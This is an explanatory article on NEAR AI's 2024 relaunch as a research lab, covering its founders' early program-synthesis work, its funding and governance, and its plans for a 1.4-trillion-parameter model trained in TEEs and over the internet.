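# The 2024 relaunch of NEAR AI as a research lab

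## What was NEAR AI before 2024, and why did its founders revive it?

NEAR AI is an artificial-intelligence research lab that Illia Polosukhin and Alexander Skidanov announced in May 2024, reviving the name of a start-up they had founded in 2017. The start-up tried to teach computers to program, and in 2018 it became the company behind the NEAR Protocol blockchain. The new lab set out to build open-source AI that its users would own.

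A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep jointly, so that no single operator can rewrite it. The people who run NEAR Protocol's computers deposit tokens, which they risk losing if they cheat. Tokens exist only as entries in the ledger, but people trade them for ordinary money. NEAR Protocol's token is called NEAR. Polosukhin explained in *User-Owned AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that nobody can fake the ledger's history as long as the owners of two-thirds of the deposited tokens follow the rules. The NEAR Foundation, a Swiss non-profit, holds funds, including tokens, for developing the protocol and the projects around it.

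### Teaching machines to code

Polosukhin came from Google, where he and seven others wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he left the same year because progress in AI seemed to be speeding up and he wanted to build products on it. He and Skidanov, a database engineer, chose to work on program synthesis, which means getting a machine to write a program from a description of what it should do. If that worked, anyone could make a computer do what only programmers could before.

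The first published results came from a kind of autocomplete for code. In June 2017, Skidanov described the model in *Making machines write and execute code #2* (AlexSkidanov 2017), a post on the programming-contest site Codeforces. The model had trained on every accepted Java solution on the site, and it predicted the next word or symbol of a program correctly 68% of the time without any knowledge of the problem being solved. Skidanov doubted that such a simple model would ever be usable in practice.

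By February 2018 the founders had a system that did read the problem, which they described in *Neural Program Search* (Polosukhin and Skidanov, 2018). It combined a neural network with a search procedure. The network reads a short English description and estimates how likely each symbol is to come next in a program, written in a small language the founders designed. The search keeps a queue of partial programs, takes the most likely one, fills its first gap with each plausible symbol and returns the results to the queue. Whenever a program is complete, the search runs it on a few sample inputs and stops if the outputs are right. The method clearly beat a standard network without search, but the test was easy. The founders had generated their 79,214 training problems by recombining a few dozen homework exercises, and they warned that a model trained on these was unlikely to handle new types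 of algorithm.

Problems in real human language were much harder. To collect them, the company paid contest programmers to describe existing solutions in plain, step-by-step English. Zavershynskyi, Skidanov and Polosukhin released the resulting dataset in July 2018 with their paper *NAPS*. It had 2,231 training examples and 485 test problems. The descriptions are close to dictation, with steps such as setting a variable to 2 and then checking whether a difference is divisible by 3. The best model still solved only 8.8% of the test problems, even though it could generate 64 programs per problem and submit one that passed the sample tests.

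Skidanov gave his explanation for the failure in May 2018, while the work was still going on, in a post titled *Are we close to machines solving ICPC problems?* (AlexSkidanov, 2018). ICPC is a university programming contest. One obstacle was data. Public code was plentiful but too noisy, and contest archives would yield perhaps 17,000 easy problems. Another was background knowledge, such as what makes three lengths the sides of a triangle, which a few dozen examples could not teach. Errors also compounded. A model that gets each symbol right 99% of the time writes a flawless 200-symbol program only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰), and a single wrong symbol usually ruins the program.

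Hardware is not on that list, but it is the main reason given in later accounts. Polosukhin told The Cognitive Revolution that the start-up probably had ten to a hundred times too little computing power, and he blamed the graphics cards of the day in *300 times faster than Ethereum*, an interview with the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. The two explanations are compatible, since far larger models later learned to program from the kind of noisy public code that Skidanov had set aside. Still, the 2018 experiments were small even for their time. Both papers used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, rather than the transformer, which Polosukhin had helped to invent.

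### From paying students to building a blockchain

NEAR AI needed hand-written training data, and by May 2018 it had paid out more than $10,000 for annotation, according to Skidanov's post. Polosukhin says that many of the annotators were computer science students in poorer countries, for whom a few dollars a day was reasonable money, and that paying them was a constant struggle. Students in China had WeChat Pay but no bank account. Ukrainian law forced anyone who received dollars to sell half of them. PayPal and TransferWise did not work everywhere. A blockchain seemed to offer a way to send payments across borders, but the existing ones were slow and hard to use, and sending cryptocurrency in 2018 was prohibitively expensive, according to the company history on NEAR's website. So the founders decided to build their own, use it themselves and return to AI. They thought this would take six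 months, but NEAR Protocol launched in 2020 and the lab followed in 2024.

Skidanov gave a different account in 2020, before the AI boom. In ForkLog's *Bitcoin's Level of Security Isn't Necessary for Most Blockchain Use Cases*, he said that he and Polosukhin had found automatic programming "impossible at the time" and had begun to move away from it. They then learned from other developers that half of all blockchain applications could not launch because the technology was slow, expensive and complicated. According to *How NEAR is formed*, an unsigned post on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the founders came to blockchain through an attempt to generate smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain, but the post cites no source for this.

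These versions can all be partly true. Documents from the time show that the company paid annotators and that its models were far from being a product. The claim that payment trouble caused the change of course rests on recollection, mostly Polosukhin's. This version best suits a return to AI because it presents the blockchain as a long detour on the way to the original goal. In Skidanov's version, the founders dropped a failed idea for a more promising one.

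### The case for coming back

The return to AI began before the lab had a name. Polosukhin dates the rebuilding of an AI team to 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and its successors did what the start-up had expected AI to do in 2018. In October 2023, NEAR (2023) advertised a special conference track called "AI is NEAR", with Polosukhin as lead speaker.

He calls the goal user-owned AI, which he defined on The Stack Overflow Podcast's *Attention isn't all we need; we need ownership too* as AI that is on the user's side and optimises for that person's wellbeing and success. The user's data must stay private, and the user must be able to verify which model is running and what went into it. Users do not have to own the hardware. User-owned AI also differs from a model with open weights, meaning one whose trained numbers anyone can download. People can test such a model, but they cannot see its training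 data, so they cannot rule out bias or hidden behaviour planted in that data.

The argument for building such AI, as it emerges from that interview and from the announcement by Polosukhin (2024), in *User-Owned AI is NEAR*, has five steps:

1. AI is becoming the decisive technology of the coming decade.
2. A few closed, profit-seeking companies control most of its development.
3. What earns those companies money diverges from what is good for their users.
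4. People therefore need an alternative that they can inspect and that answers to them.
5. A non-profit with a token economy can pay for one.

The claim that AI is decisive is the easiest to accept, and the founders' abandoned project is good evidence for it, because describing a program in English and getting working code back is now common practice, known as vibe coding. The founders were less reliable on timing. Skidanov recalled that in 2015 something like a technological singularity had seemed a year away, and in 2017 Polosukhin expected a wave that arrived about five years later. On the podcast he went further and called AI the last technology, on the grounds that it will develop everything that comes after it, but the argument doesn't need so strong a claim.

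In May 2024 it was fair to say that a few closed companies controlled the most capable models, but this has become less true. Meta's Llama and the models of the Chinese lab DeepSeek are free to download, and when DeepSeek released an updated model in March 2025, Fast Company Middle East put the gap between Chinese and American labs at a few months. Polosukhin responds that a lab that gives its weights away earns nothing from their use to fund the next model, so open releases last only as long as somebody subsidises them. He would therefore publish the data and code that go into a model but keep the finished weights encrypted and charge for each use. This is a coherent business plan, but it is much less open than what most programmers mean by open source.

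He illustrates the incentive problem with the A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different groups of users and keeps the one that performs better. If the company measures revenue and the manipulative version earns more, it releases that version without anyone having intended to manipulate users. This is plausible, and he cites Facebook's history as a precedent, but he offers no measurement from an AI product. He also doesn't show that tokens would solve the problem. In the scheme he outlined to The Cognitive Revolution, whoever starts a model issues a token for it, distributes the tokens in exchange for data, computing power and research, and passes the revenue on to the holders, who gain from heavy use just as shareholders do. Any improvement would have to come from users being able to see what went into a model and leave if they disliked it.

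The step from "companies have bad incentives" to "people need user-owned AI" is the weakest of the five. Regulation, outside audits or publicly funded labs might address the same worry. Polosukhin's reason for a new structure was that one more company would end up like the others, but that is only a reason not to found a company. It is also unclear how user-owned AI would protect people other than its user. In a second interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *A Positive Vision for the Future*, he argued that no AI can suit all of humanity's values and that each should instead align with its own user's. He said an honest AI would not stop a user who is prepared to lie to business partners, because the user would lie to the AI as well. That may be true of a single lie, but it is less convincing when an assistant can negotiate with thousands of people at once.

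The announcement mentions "ample financial resources" but gives no figure. ForkLog reports a $150 million fundraising round in January 2022, and CoinDesk's *Near Protocol's Token Almost Doubles in a Week* (2024) put the token's total market value at $7.45 billion that March. Neither number is the foundation's budget. The market value counts everyone's tokens, and a foundation that sold its own in bulk would push the price down. A token treasury can pay for a research team, but whether it can also pay for frontier models depends on the token's price, which nearly doubled within a week in 2024 and could just as easily halve. The Cognitive Revolution's host put the cost of one such model at $160 million.

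### Wealth, recall and publicity

Even with enough money, someone has to decide what to build. If votes are proportional to token holdings, the richest holders have the most say, and "user-owned" comes to mean owned by a few large users. Concentrated ownership could also threaten the ledger's security, which is no longer guaranteed if the owners of more than a third of the deposited tokens collude. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, asked Polosukhin whether some tastemaker would still choose which model was good. Polosukhin replied that he would be only one participant in a marketplace, where anyone else could start a rival model on the same infrastructure. This would remove the single gatekeeper, but the wealthy would keep their advantage because a model needs backers before it has users. NEAR has also experimented with AI delegates, programs that vote on behalf of token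 holders. These save people the reading but still represent only those who hold tokens.

Openness lets outsiders check a model's training data for bias and sabotage, which is a real gain over closed systems, but it also makes misuse harder to stop. Labenz pointed out that a company that discovers its model is helping someone make a bioweapon can, in the worst case, switch it off, whereas nobody can recall a model that runs on machines all over the world. Polosukhin answered that the community could vote to leave dangerous material out of the training data, and could filter a model's answers before they leave the protected hardware it runs on. He conceded that people can retrain models to get around these measures, which he thought would only slow misuse down. He said the robust solution is to make society more resilient, with pathogen scanners in every building's air conditioning and faster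 mRNA vaccines. He also dismissed misuse as a reason for companies' secrecy and said they should admit that they are protecting their income.

His reply is candid about the limits of filters. The problem is that it makes the safety of an open model depend on public-health defences that do not yet exist and that no AI lab can build. Encrypted weights would help somewhat, because it is harder to remove the filters from a model that never leaves protected hardware. But if the data and code are public, anyone with enough computing power can train a copy without filters.

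The founders may also have had a financial motive for returning to AI, since they held NEAR tokens and AI news could raise the price. On 11 March 2024, ten weeks before the announcement, CoinDesk reported that NEAR had risen from $3.60 to $7.00 in six days. It attributed the rise largely to Polosukhin's coming appearance on a panel with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The wider market was also rising. Bitcoin had just hit a record, and other AI-themed tokens had gained more than 30% in a week, but NEAR gained 94%. Skidanov said in 2020 that every employee had tokens, and Polosukhin has described his own portfolio as mainly NEAR.

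ForkLog asked Polosukhin directly about chasing hype, citing a stablecoin launched when stablecoins were in fashion, a partnership with a fitness app when paying people to exercise was, and now AI. He denied it and said the aim had always been to give people control of their own assets, with each product a way to reach more people. The papers of 2017 and 2018 are a better defence, because they show that the two founders worked on AI before they had a token to promote. Few of the cryptocurrency projects that took up AI in 2023 had a similar record. But the papers don't explain why the founders returned to AI in the spring of 2024, when both a sincere belief in the technology and a large holding of NEAR would have been reasons to do so.

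## Who led the lab, who paid for it, and how was it announced?

Polosukhin and Skidanov led the lab together, and the NEAR Foundation funded it. Polosukhin had been the Foundation's chief executive since November 2023, half a year before the announcement, so he spoke for both the lab and its funder. Neither organisation has disclosed how much the funding was or how many people it paid for.

### Skidanov's return

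Skidanov has a master's degree in computer science from Izhevsk State Technical University in Russia. According to IQ.wiki's *Alex Skidanov* (2024), a user-edited profile, he worked at Microsoft from October 2009 to April 2011, then spent five years at MemSQL, a database start-up, where he became director of engineering before leaving in July 2016. The Org's *Alexander Skidanov* lists the same jobs and adds that he led an overhaul of MemSQL's parser and binder, which break down a written query and match its terms to the stored data. That work was reasonable preparation for getting machines to read and write code. He and Polosukhin founded NEAR AI in 2017.

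Skidanov later worked at OpenAI, before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. This may be his most useful experience for the lab, because Polosukhin had left Google in 2017 and Skidanov was the founder who had recently worked at the kind of company they meant to compete with. Yet neither profile includes OpenAI, and in the announcement Polosukhin referred only to "Alex's AI experience". There are no public dates for when Skidanov left NEAR, when he joined and left OpenAI, or when he returned. He was still giving interviews as NEAR's co-founder in 2020, and he was leading the lab by 22 May 2024.

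Accounts differ on whether Skidanov led the lab alone. The May post names both men, Skidanov first. In November the news site Cointelegraph described Skidanov as the head, and Polosukhin (2024), in *2024 NEAR Year In Review*, recalled the May announcement as one "with co-founder Alex Skidanov leading R&D". Most likely Skidanov ran the research from day to day, while Polosukhin, who had a foundation to manage, helped set the direction and did much of the public speaking. In November 2024, Polosukhin presented the lab's largest project in *NEAR AI Launches Research Hub to Build the Next Frontier AI Model*.

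### From a town hall to Bangkok

Polosukhin told NEAR's core employees first, at an online town hall on 10 April 2024. A reporter obtained the slides, and CoinDesk published *NEAR to Hire Artificial-Intelligence Engineers as Part of AI Roadmap* the same day. According to the slides, NEAR would hire AI engineers "soon", its product team would plan the AI work over a three-to-six-month transition, and a public announcement would follow in May. The website near.ai would carry the information.

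The slides also tied AI to chain abstraction, NEAR's existing effort to let people use many blockchains without dealing with the differences between them. AI was supposed to speed up development and make the products easier to use. CoinDesk mentioned neither a research lab nor Skidanov, so a reader in April would have concluded that a blockchain organisation was adding some AI engineers.

In the post of 22 May, Polosukhin kept to the timetable and also set out two efforts. In the short term, the Foundation would invest in infrastructure that any AI project could use, such as tools for collecting data, rewarding creators, finding computing power and verifying how a model was trained. For the longer term, he argued that AI was still a research problem and said that he and Skidanov had "recently started" a lab to work on it, beginning with AI Developer. They were already recruiting a team of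 researchers. He gave no deadline for any of this.

A day later he promoted the lab on a podcast, Encrypted's *Near AI Is Back* (2024). According to the episode's description, user-owned AI would arrive "within the next 3-6 months", which in April had been the time allowed for planning the work. The description may be a garbled version of the earlier news, but listeners could easily have expected a product by November.

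In July Polosukhin took the founders' case to a larger audience in Brussels at EthCC, a yearly conference for people who build on the Ethereum blockchain. The only detailed account is NEAR's own, *EthCC 2024* (2024). He gave one talk arguing for user-owned AI and another on AI Developer and a planned "NEAR AI Hub". On 11 July NEAR also held a technology showcase with live demonstrations of AI-powered blockchain applications from around the ecosystem. The Foundation had advertised it as a chance to hear from the start-ups in its incubator. NEAR called AI Developer a "concept" and reported no demonstration of it.

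Skidanov spoke on 20 September at the Open Source AI Summit in Singapore, for which more than 1,100 people had signed up. The programme, KryptoPlanet's *Open Source AI Summit Singapore* (2024), lists him as co-founder of both NEAR AI and NEAR Protocol. His twenty-minute talk, on the path to an open web and user-owned AI, was scheduled first after the welcome. The event was a friendly one for him, since NEAR co-hosted it and two of the start-ups in the Foundation's incubator were among the sponsors.

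*Alex* is a set of undated notes by Gold, who attended a talk by "Alex" of NEAR at an Open Source AI Summit, very probably this one. The notes list the high cost of training large models as one of the main obstacles to open-source AI. The short-term solution was to fine-tune existing models (train them a little further for a particular purpose) and to build agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. The initiative would also give researchers computing power and models on a shared platform, in the hope of attracting the best of them.

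If the notes do come from Singapore, the lab's public ambitions grew greatly over the next seven weeks. On 25 October, Gurel (2024) interviewed both founders about topics that included training AI on computers in many places. The interview, *Revisiting The Fundamentals of Crypto x AI with NEAR*, was for an online event that NEAR helped to sponsor. NEAR's annual conference, Redacted, opened in Bangkok on 10 November. There the lab announced that it would train a model with 1.4 trillion parameters, far larger than any open model of the time, and released early versions of the Research Hub and of an assistant that could act on a user's behalf. According to Polosukhin, 1,200 people attended the conference and 1,600 took part in its programming contest.

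The lab took six months to get from the announcement to something outsiders could try, which is quick for a new research group. It is harder to tell how people with no stake in the project saw it, because NEAR or its partners organised, sponsored or reported most of these events. The main exception is the April slides, which were leaked.

### Who supervised the lab?

In 2024 the lab seems to have been part of the NEAR Foundation. Hyperbolic, a start-up that pools computing power from many owners, agreed that year to run the lab's AI tools on its network, and its announcement described NEAR AI as an R&D effort "within the NEAR Foundation". NEAR AI's later *Private Chat Terms of Service* (2025) names the provider as Jasnah Inc., a separate Delaware corporation that does business as NEAR AI. The terms for another product, which NEAR AI (2026) updated on 29 October 2026, name the same company.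 Neither document gives Jasnah's date of incorporation, owners or directors, so it is unclear whether the company existed when the founders announced the lab. There is also no public list of board members for the lab itself.

If the lab was part of the NEAR Foundation, the Foundation Council was responsible for supervising it. The Council works much like a company's board of directors. The Foundation says on an undated governance page that the Council has ultimate control, and that the executives who manage daily business report to it and seek its approval for significant decisions where necessary.

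Polosukhin had rejoined the Council in the autumn of 2023. The NEAR Foundation later named three other members: Diogo Mónica, the new chair, who had founded the cryptocurrency custodian Anchorage Digital; Richard Muirhead of the investment firm Fabric; and Chris Donovan, then the Foundation's chief executive. Soon afterwards, Polosukhin replaced Donovan as chief executive. Donovan became chief operating officer and kept his Council seat, according to the Foundation's *Enter the Black Dragon*, which welcomed the move to a "founder-led organization".

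If the Council had the same members in May 2024, two of the four ran the Foundation from day to day, and one of them, Polosukhin, also co-led the lab. With an ordinary research grant, a scientist asks for money, an executive at the funder decides on the request, and a board checks what the executive does. Polosukhin could propose a budget as the lab's co-leader, approve it as chief executive, and vote on it as a Council member. The public record doesn't show whether the Council voted on the lab, or whether he abstained when the Council discussed it.

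This may be less troubling than it sounds, because plenty of chief executives keep a research group under their own direction, and if the lab was just a department, its budget was an internal matter. Mónica and Muirhead held no executive post at the Foundation and could have objected. Swiss law provides another check, because a *Stiftung*, the type of foundation that NEAR uses, may spend its money only on its stated purpose and answers to a regulator. But the NEAR Foundation describes its mission as enabling "community driven innovation to benefit people around the world", which covers almost any research lab, so the rule would not have helped the Council judge whether this one was a good use of money.

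The lab, a research group under the Foundation's own chief executive, is harder to reconcile with the Foundation's account of how it works. On the same page, the Foundation says it mainly supports others in the ecosystem, avoids running operations itself and aims to shrink its role over time.

The larger gap is who owns Jasnah. If the Foundation owns all of it, any profit from the lab's work stays with the non-profit. If private shareholders own part of it, they could profit from research that a charity paid for, so it would matter who they are and who agreed the terms. There is no evidence of anything improper, but the two organisations have remained close. In October 2025 the NEAR Foundation (2025) announced an executive who was both its own chief product officer and the general manager of NEAR AI, and NEAR AI's company page credits a Foundation lawyer among its supporting staff. Outsiders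 cannot tell which side such a person negotiates for when the two organisations' interests differ.

### The money and the staff

In the May post, Polosukhin promised that the Foundation "will invest" in AI infrastructure for the whole ecosystem, but he wrote only that "we" would hire researchers for the lab and invest in the research. If the lab was part of the Foundation, it is fairly safe to infer that the Foundation paid for it.

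The Foundation could afford a research team. The NEAR Foundation (2023) published its holdings for the end of June 2023, and The Block's *Near Foundation to cut staff by 40%, says treasury 'remains strong'* reported Polosukhin's figures for January 2024.

| | End of June 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $349 million | $285 million |
| NEAR tokens | 315 million | 305 million |
| Value of those tokens | $435 million | $1.1 billion |
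| Investments and loans | $90 million | $70 million |

The Foundation's treasury grew from about $0.9 billion to almost $1.5 billion only because the price of NEAR rose from $1.38 to about $3.60. It held fewer tokens than before, and its cash had fallen by $64 million in roughly half a year. Cash is the safer measure of what the Foundation could commit to salaries and computing. The founders later expected their giant model to cost $160 million, more than half of the cash that remained.

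Polosukhin released the January figures while announcing that the Foundation would cut 40% of its staff. A review had found that the Foundation moved too slowly or tried to do too many things at once, and he promised "a narrower and higher-impact set of activities", The Block reported. Four months later the Foundation was backing an AI lab. Polosukhin may have had AI research in mind as one of those activities, in which case the cuts made room for it. If not, the Foundation took on one of the most expensive kinds of research soon after concluding that it was overstretched.

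NEAR never published the lab's budget, its spending in 2024 or the amount of computing power it bought. NEAR's accounts might have shown how the lab was funded, but the last quarterly transparency report in the archive on its website covers the second quarter of 2023.

What the Foundation did for outside start-ups is better documented, though here too the sums are missing. In June 2024 the NEAR Foundation picked six companies for an AI incubator:

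- Mizu, which was building a shared store of open training data
- Pond, whose models predict how people will behave on a blockchain
- Nevermined, which handles payments for AI services
- Ringfence, which helps artists earn money from their work
- Hyperbolic and Exabits, which supply computing power

The programme lasted twelve weeks, with further phases until May 2025. It offered expert advice, computing power, help with launching a token and "funding opportunities" of unstated size. Polosukhin and Skidanov also held open online office hours every Tuesday. The incubator was separate from the lab, but Hyperbolic both received the Foundation's support and supplied the lab. Hyperbolic did not give a price when it announced the supply deal.

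In the year-end review, Polosukhin wrote that teams in three of the Foundation's start-up programmes had raised $50.5 million, and that teams across the NEAR ecosystem had raised $146 million from outside investors in 2024. This money went to other companies, not to the lab, and many of those companies had nothing to do with AI. Even the $50.5 million includes money raised by teams in a programme devoted to chain abstraction.

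The lab's size in 2024 is also unclear. Polosukhin's posts of May, November and December give no headcount and name nobody who worked there apart from the founders. NEAR AI now lists eleven people on its company page, but that doesn't show how many it employed two years earlier. The Research Hub suggests that the founders never planned to employ most of their researchers. In the launch post, Polosukhin imagined a thousand outsiders entering the first round of a competition, with the lab supplying the resources and about twenty of the best staying on to finish the model.

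## What did the lab plan to build, and could the plan work?

In June 2024, a month after announcing the lab, Polosukhin published a plan for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. The cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, relaying a report by Foresight News, summarised its three stages:

1. The lab builds an AI Developer by teaching machines to code.
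2. It builds an AI Researcher, which uses the AI Developer to carry out research.
3. AI researchers speed up science in general and move towards an AGI that everyone shares.

Polosukhin also promised that development would always be open source and that the lab would release its software, datasets and models for others to build on. The summary includes no dates and no test for when the lab should move to the next stage.

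The order is sensible, since a system that programs well can already do part of an AI researcher's job, much of which is writing code and running experiments. The third stage is a much bigger step, because a computer can check a program in seconds, while a claim about a new drug may take years of trials to test.

### From a request to a working application

In the May announcement, Polosukhin described the AI Developer as a way to build complete blockchain applications "from user intents". The fullest account of how it would work is in Gold's notes on the summit talk.

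Suppose a charity wants an application that collects donations and releases them to a school once they reach a target. One agent acts as product manager, turning the charity's request into a formal specification and revising it with the charity until they agree. Other agents then write the parts, such as the web page that donors see and the smart contract that holds the money. Automatic tests run the code, and the agents try again wherever it fails. The smart contract also undergoes formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The proof covers every possible sequence of donations, not just those a test tries, and can establish that nobody can withdraw the money early.

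Code was a good place to start because a machine can test it. A model can write thousands of programs and get immediate feedback on which ones work, without needing a person to judge each one, as it would with essays. Gold's notes also give two practical reasons. The NEAR ecosystem was short of developers, and the project would let the lab try out tools and infrastructure that its later research would need.

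Formal verification was the ambitious part of the design. According to the talk, it took a great deal of time, but it has since become faster. The Block's *AI-assisted hacking is outpacing traditional code reviews, NEAR co-founder says* (2026) reports that a group working on the cryptocurrency Zcash used AI to help prove that a new part of its system cannot contain the kind of counterfeiting bug found in an older part. The group said that AI had cut such work from years to weeks. Polosukhin pointed out in the same article that nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a separate check will reject a faulty one. Certora, a verification company, has worked on a very similar process. *Harnessing LLMs to generate secure code*, by Sagiv and Toman, describes using language models and formal verification to turn an informal specification into a smart contract that provably satisfies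 it.

The weak point is the specification. If the charity forgets to mention refunds, the agents can write a contract that passes verification but permanently keeps the donations when the target is missed. Programmers make this mistake too, but they can read a formal specification. The AI Developer was for people who can't, so they would have to rely on the agent's plain-English account of what it had written.

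### A ladder of contests

Coinlive's summary of the June plan did not mention a giant model. In Bangkok that November, the lab announced plans for a model with 1.4 trillion parameters, 3.4 times the size of Meta's largest Llama. In his launch post, Polosukhin argued that the next generation of leading models would have more than a trillion parameters and that only large companies could afford to train them.

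The lab planned to find the people and methods through its Research Hub. Every month the hub would start a contest to train the best model with 0.5 billion parameters. The best entrants would go on to train models with 2 billion parameters, then 8, 30, 70, 350 and finally 1,400 billion. As the field narrowed from perhaps 1,000 people to about 20, the computing power would grow, and the researchers would compete less and cooperate more.

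Entrants trained their models on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and the Hub ranked the models by perplexity. These details come from Coinlive's *Near.ai → NEAR Protocol → NEAR AI*, a repost of an article by the investment firm IOSG, which had invested in NEAR in 2018 and so was not a neutral observer. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next text token, which is a word or piece of a word and is unrelated to cryptocurrency tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely text tokens.

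Established labs also try ideas on small models first, as Polosukhin told The Cognitive Revolution. They do it because small models need so little computing. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to a model's size, the computing needed grows with the square of the size, so the final model needs almost eight million times as much as a model in the first contest. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, but many of these failures would show up at the intermediate levels, before the lab trained the largest models. Perplexity is a reasonable measure for the early contests, though a model can predict web pages well and still be bad at following instructions.

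A good researcher's reason for taking part is less clear. IOSG wrote that NEAR was still planning how to reward contestants and divide the rights to their models, so someone who found a valuable trick would have had to share it before knowing what they would get in return.

### Copying for free, paying for use

Polosukhin's plan to encrypt the weights and charge for each use depended on trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor. In his example, Alice wants to run a program on Bob's computer without trusting Bob. With a TEE, she can be sure that Bob's machine is running exactly the program she sent and that Bob cannot see what it is doing. The processor proves which program is running by computing a fingerprint of the code and signing it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The hardware keeps Bob from seeing the data by encrypting it whenever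 it leaves the protected chips.

In rough outline, the scheme for a language model would have the lab train it inside TEEs, so that the finished weights never leave them unencrypted. Anyone could copy the encrypted file, but only a machine with a TEE running the approved software could decrypt it, and that software would answer a request only if the user paid. The hardware's owner and the holders of the model's own cryptocurrency token would split the fees. The token was also meant to raise the expected $160 million.

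The protection slows inference only slightly. Polosukhin told The Cognitive Revolution that it slowed NEAR's systems by 1–5%. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 1–3% on Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than the H100s that Polosukhin mentioned at the launch. Standard software ran 30–40% slower until they configured it properly.

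Security is more doubtful. Labenz suggested to Polosukhin that a government with enough engineers could probably break into one of these chips. Polosukhin replied that an attack would be extremely expensive and would reveal only some random person's questions, perhaps about which cat to pick. This is a good argument about users' privacy, since an attacker would have to break into many machines to find anything worth reading, but a poor one about the model itself. All the machines would hold the same weights, worth $160 million or more, so an attacker who broke into one could publish them for anyone to use for free.

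Size was another problem, because the planned model would not have fitted on the hardware that Polosukhin named when he launched it. He said in the interview that the protection worked only within a single machine with eight GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), which he thought was enough for all the open models of the time. But eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and the planned model's 1.4 trillion parameters would take up 2,800 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, or 700 if compressed to 4 bits. Newer chips have more memory and could hold a compressed version, but a machine with eight of them costs far more than most users could afford.

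Training inside TEEs is much harder than inference. In the most common method, each GPU works on different text, then shares its gradients (proposed corrections to the model's parameters) with all the others. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPUs pass the gradients around a ring in pieces. With TEEs switched on, every GPU has to encrypt each piece it sends and decrypt and check each piece it receives, and the number of steps grows with the number of GPUs. On just four GPUs, training with TEEs took 8.7 times as long on average as it did without them, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger batches reduced GPT-2-XL's training time to about 3 times the normal duration. The 1.4-trillion-parameter model would have needed tens of thousands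 of GPUs, and therefore many more steps.

### Was $160 million enough?

The lab did not publish the calculation behind its $160 million, but a rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each text token, which is also the rule behind the figures that Epoch AI, a research group, publishes for other models. A common rule of thumb, from DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 text tokens per parameter. For 1.4 trillion parameters this means 28 trillion text tokens, about twice as many as DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and the total comes to

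6 × (1.4 × 10¹²) × (28 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

The training time depends on how fast the chips run in practice, which is well below their advertised maximum. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on machines with eight B200 GPUs each. The amount of text each machine processed in 20 minutes implies that one B200 performed about 530 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the planned model would need about 123 million GPU-hours, or 51,000 B200s running for 100 days.

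So $160 million would be enough only if a B200 cost no more than $1.30 an hour, and each extra dollar per hour would add $123 million. At $3 an hour, the run would cost about $370 million. This assumes one successful run and excludes failed attempts, salaries and data. H100s would take longer. The estimate agrees better with Polosukhin's own launch post, which put the cost of training such a model at "hundreds of millions of dollars".

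A different design could have greatly reduced the computing needed. The estimate assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token. If the planned model had used a tenth of its parameters per token and trained on the same text, it would have needed only 12 million GPU-hours, and $160 million would have been more than enough. Polosukhin didn't specify in his launch post which kind of model he had in mind. By the time of the interview, he thought the cost was falling anyway.

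If token holders received a hypothetical $1 for every million text tokens processed, users would have to process 160 trillion text tokens for the holders to recover $160 million. Polosukhin wrote that TEEs would let the community "be certain that the investment will pay off", but TEEs can only enforce payment for using a model, not ensure demand for it. Anyone with the right hardware could run Llama for the price of the computing alone, so the new model would have had to be enough of an improvement to justify its fee. The lab also intended to publish the data and code, so a richer competitor could have trained its own version without paying for the research, and then charged less.

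### Training over the internet

A lab that could afford 51,000 GPUs would usually put them in one building, because the chips have to exchange corrections, several times a second according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. But Polosukhin wanted a model that people could train over a slow or widely scattered network.

Ordinary methods are far too slow for this. One copy of the gradients for 1.4 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, is 2.8 terabytes, and sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes more than six hours. If the lab had trained on batches as large as DeepSeek's, it would have needed about 440,000 such exchanges, which would take more than 300 years. Cointelegraph reported in November 2024 that Skidanov had admitted that the technology for training such a model on a decentralised network did not yet exist.

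Some of it did exist, but only for much smaller models. In 2023 DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps. The sites then combine their changes and start again from the result. This reduces communication 500-fold with only a small loss of quality, and would have cut the 300 years to about 230 days. But the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computing power by a third, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre.

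Later researchers also learned to shrink the updates. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only the largest changes, at 2 bits each, keeping the rest to add to a later update. This made the updates more than 146 times smaller. Participants spent 20 minutes computing for every 70 seconds communicating, over ordinary internet connections. For a model with 1.4 trillion parameters, an update compressed the same way would be about 38 gigabytes and would take five minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. Every participant would also have to download everyone else's updates.

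The main remaining obstacle is therefore the amount of computing rather than the slow connection. The table compares the planned model with some of the largest models trained over the internet. The operation counts are estimates from the same six-per-parameter rule.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Text tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
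| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
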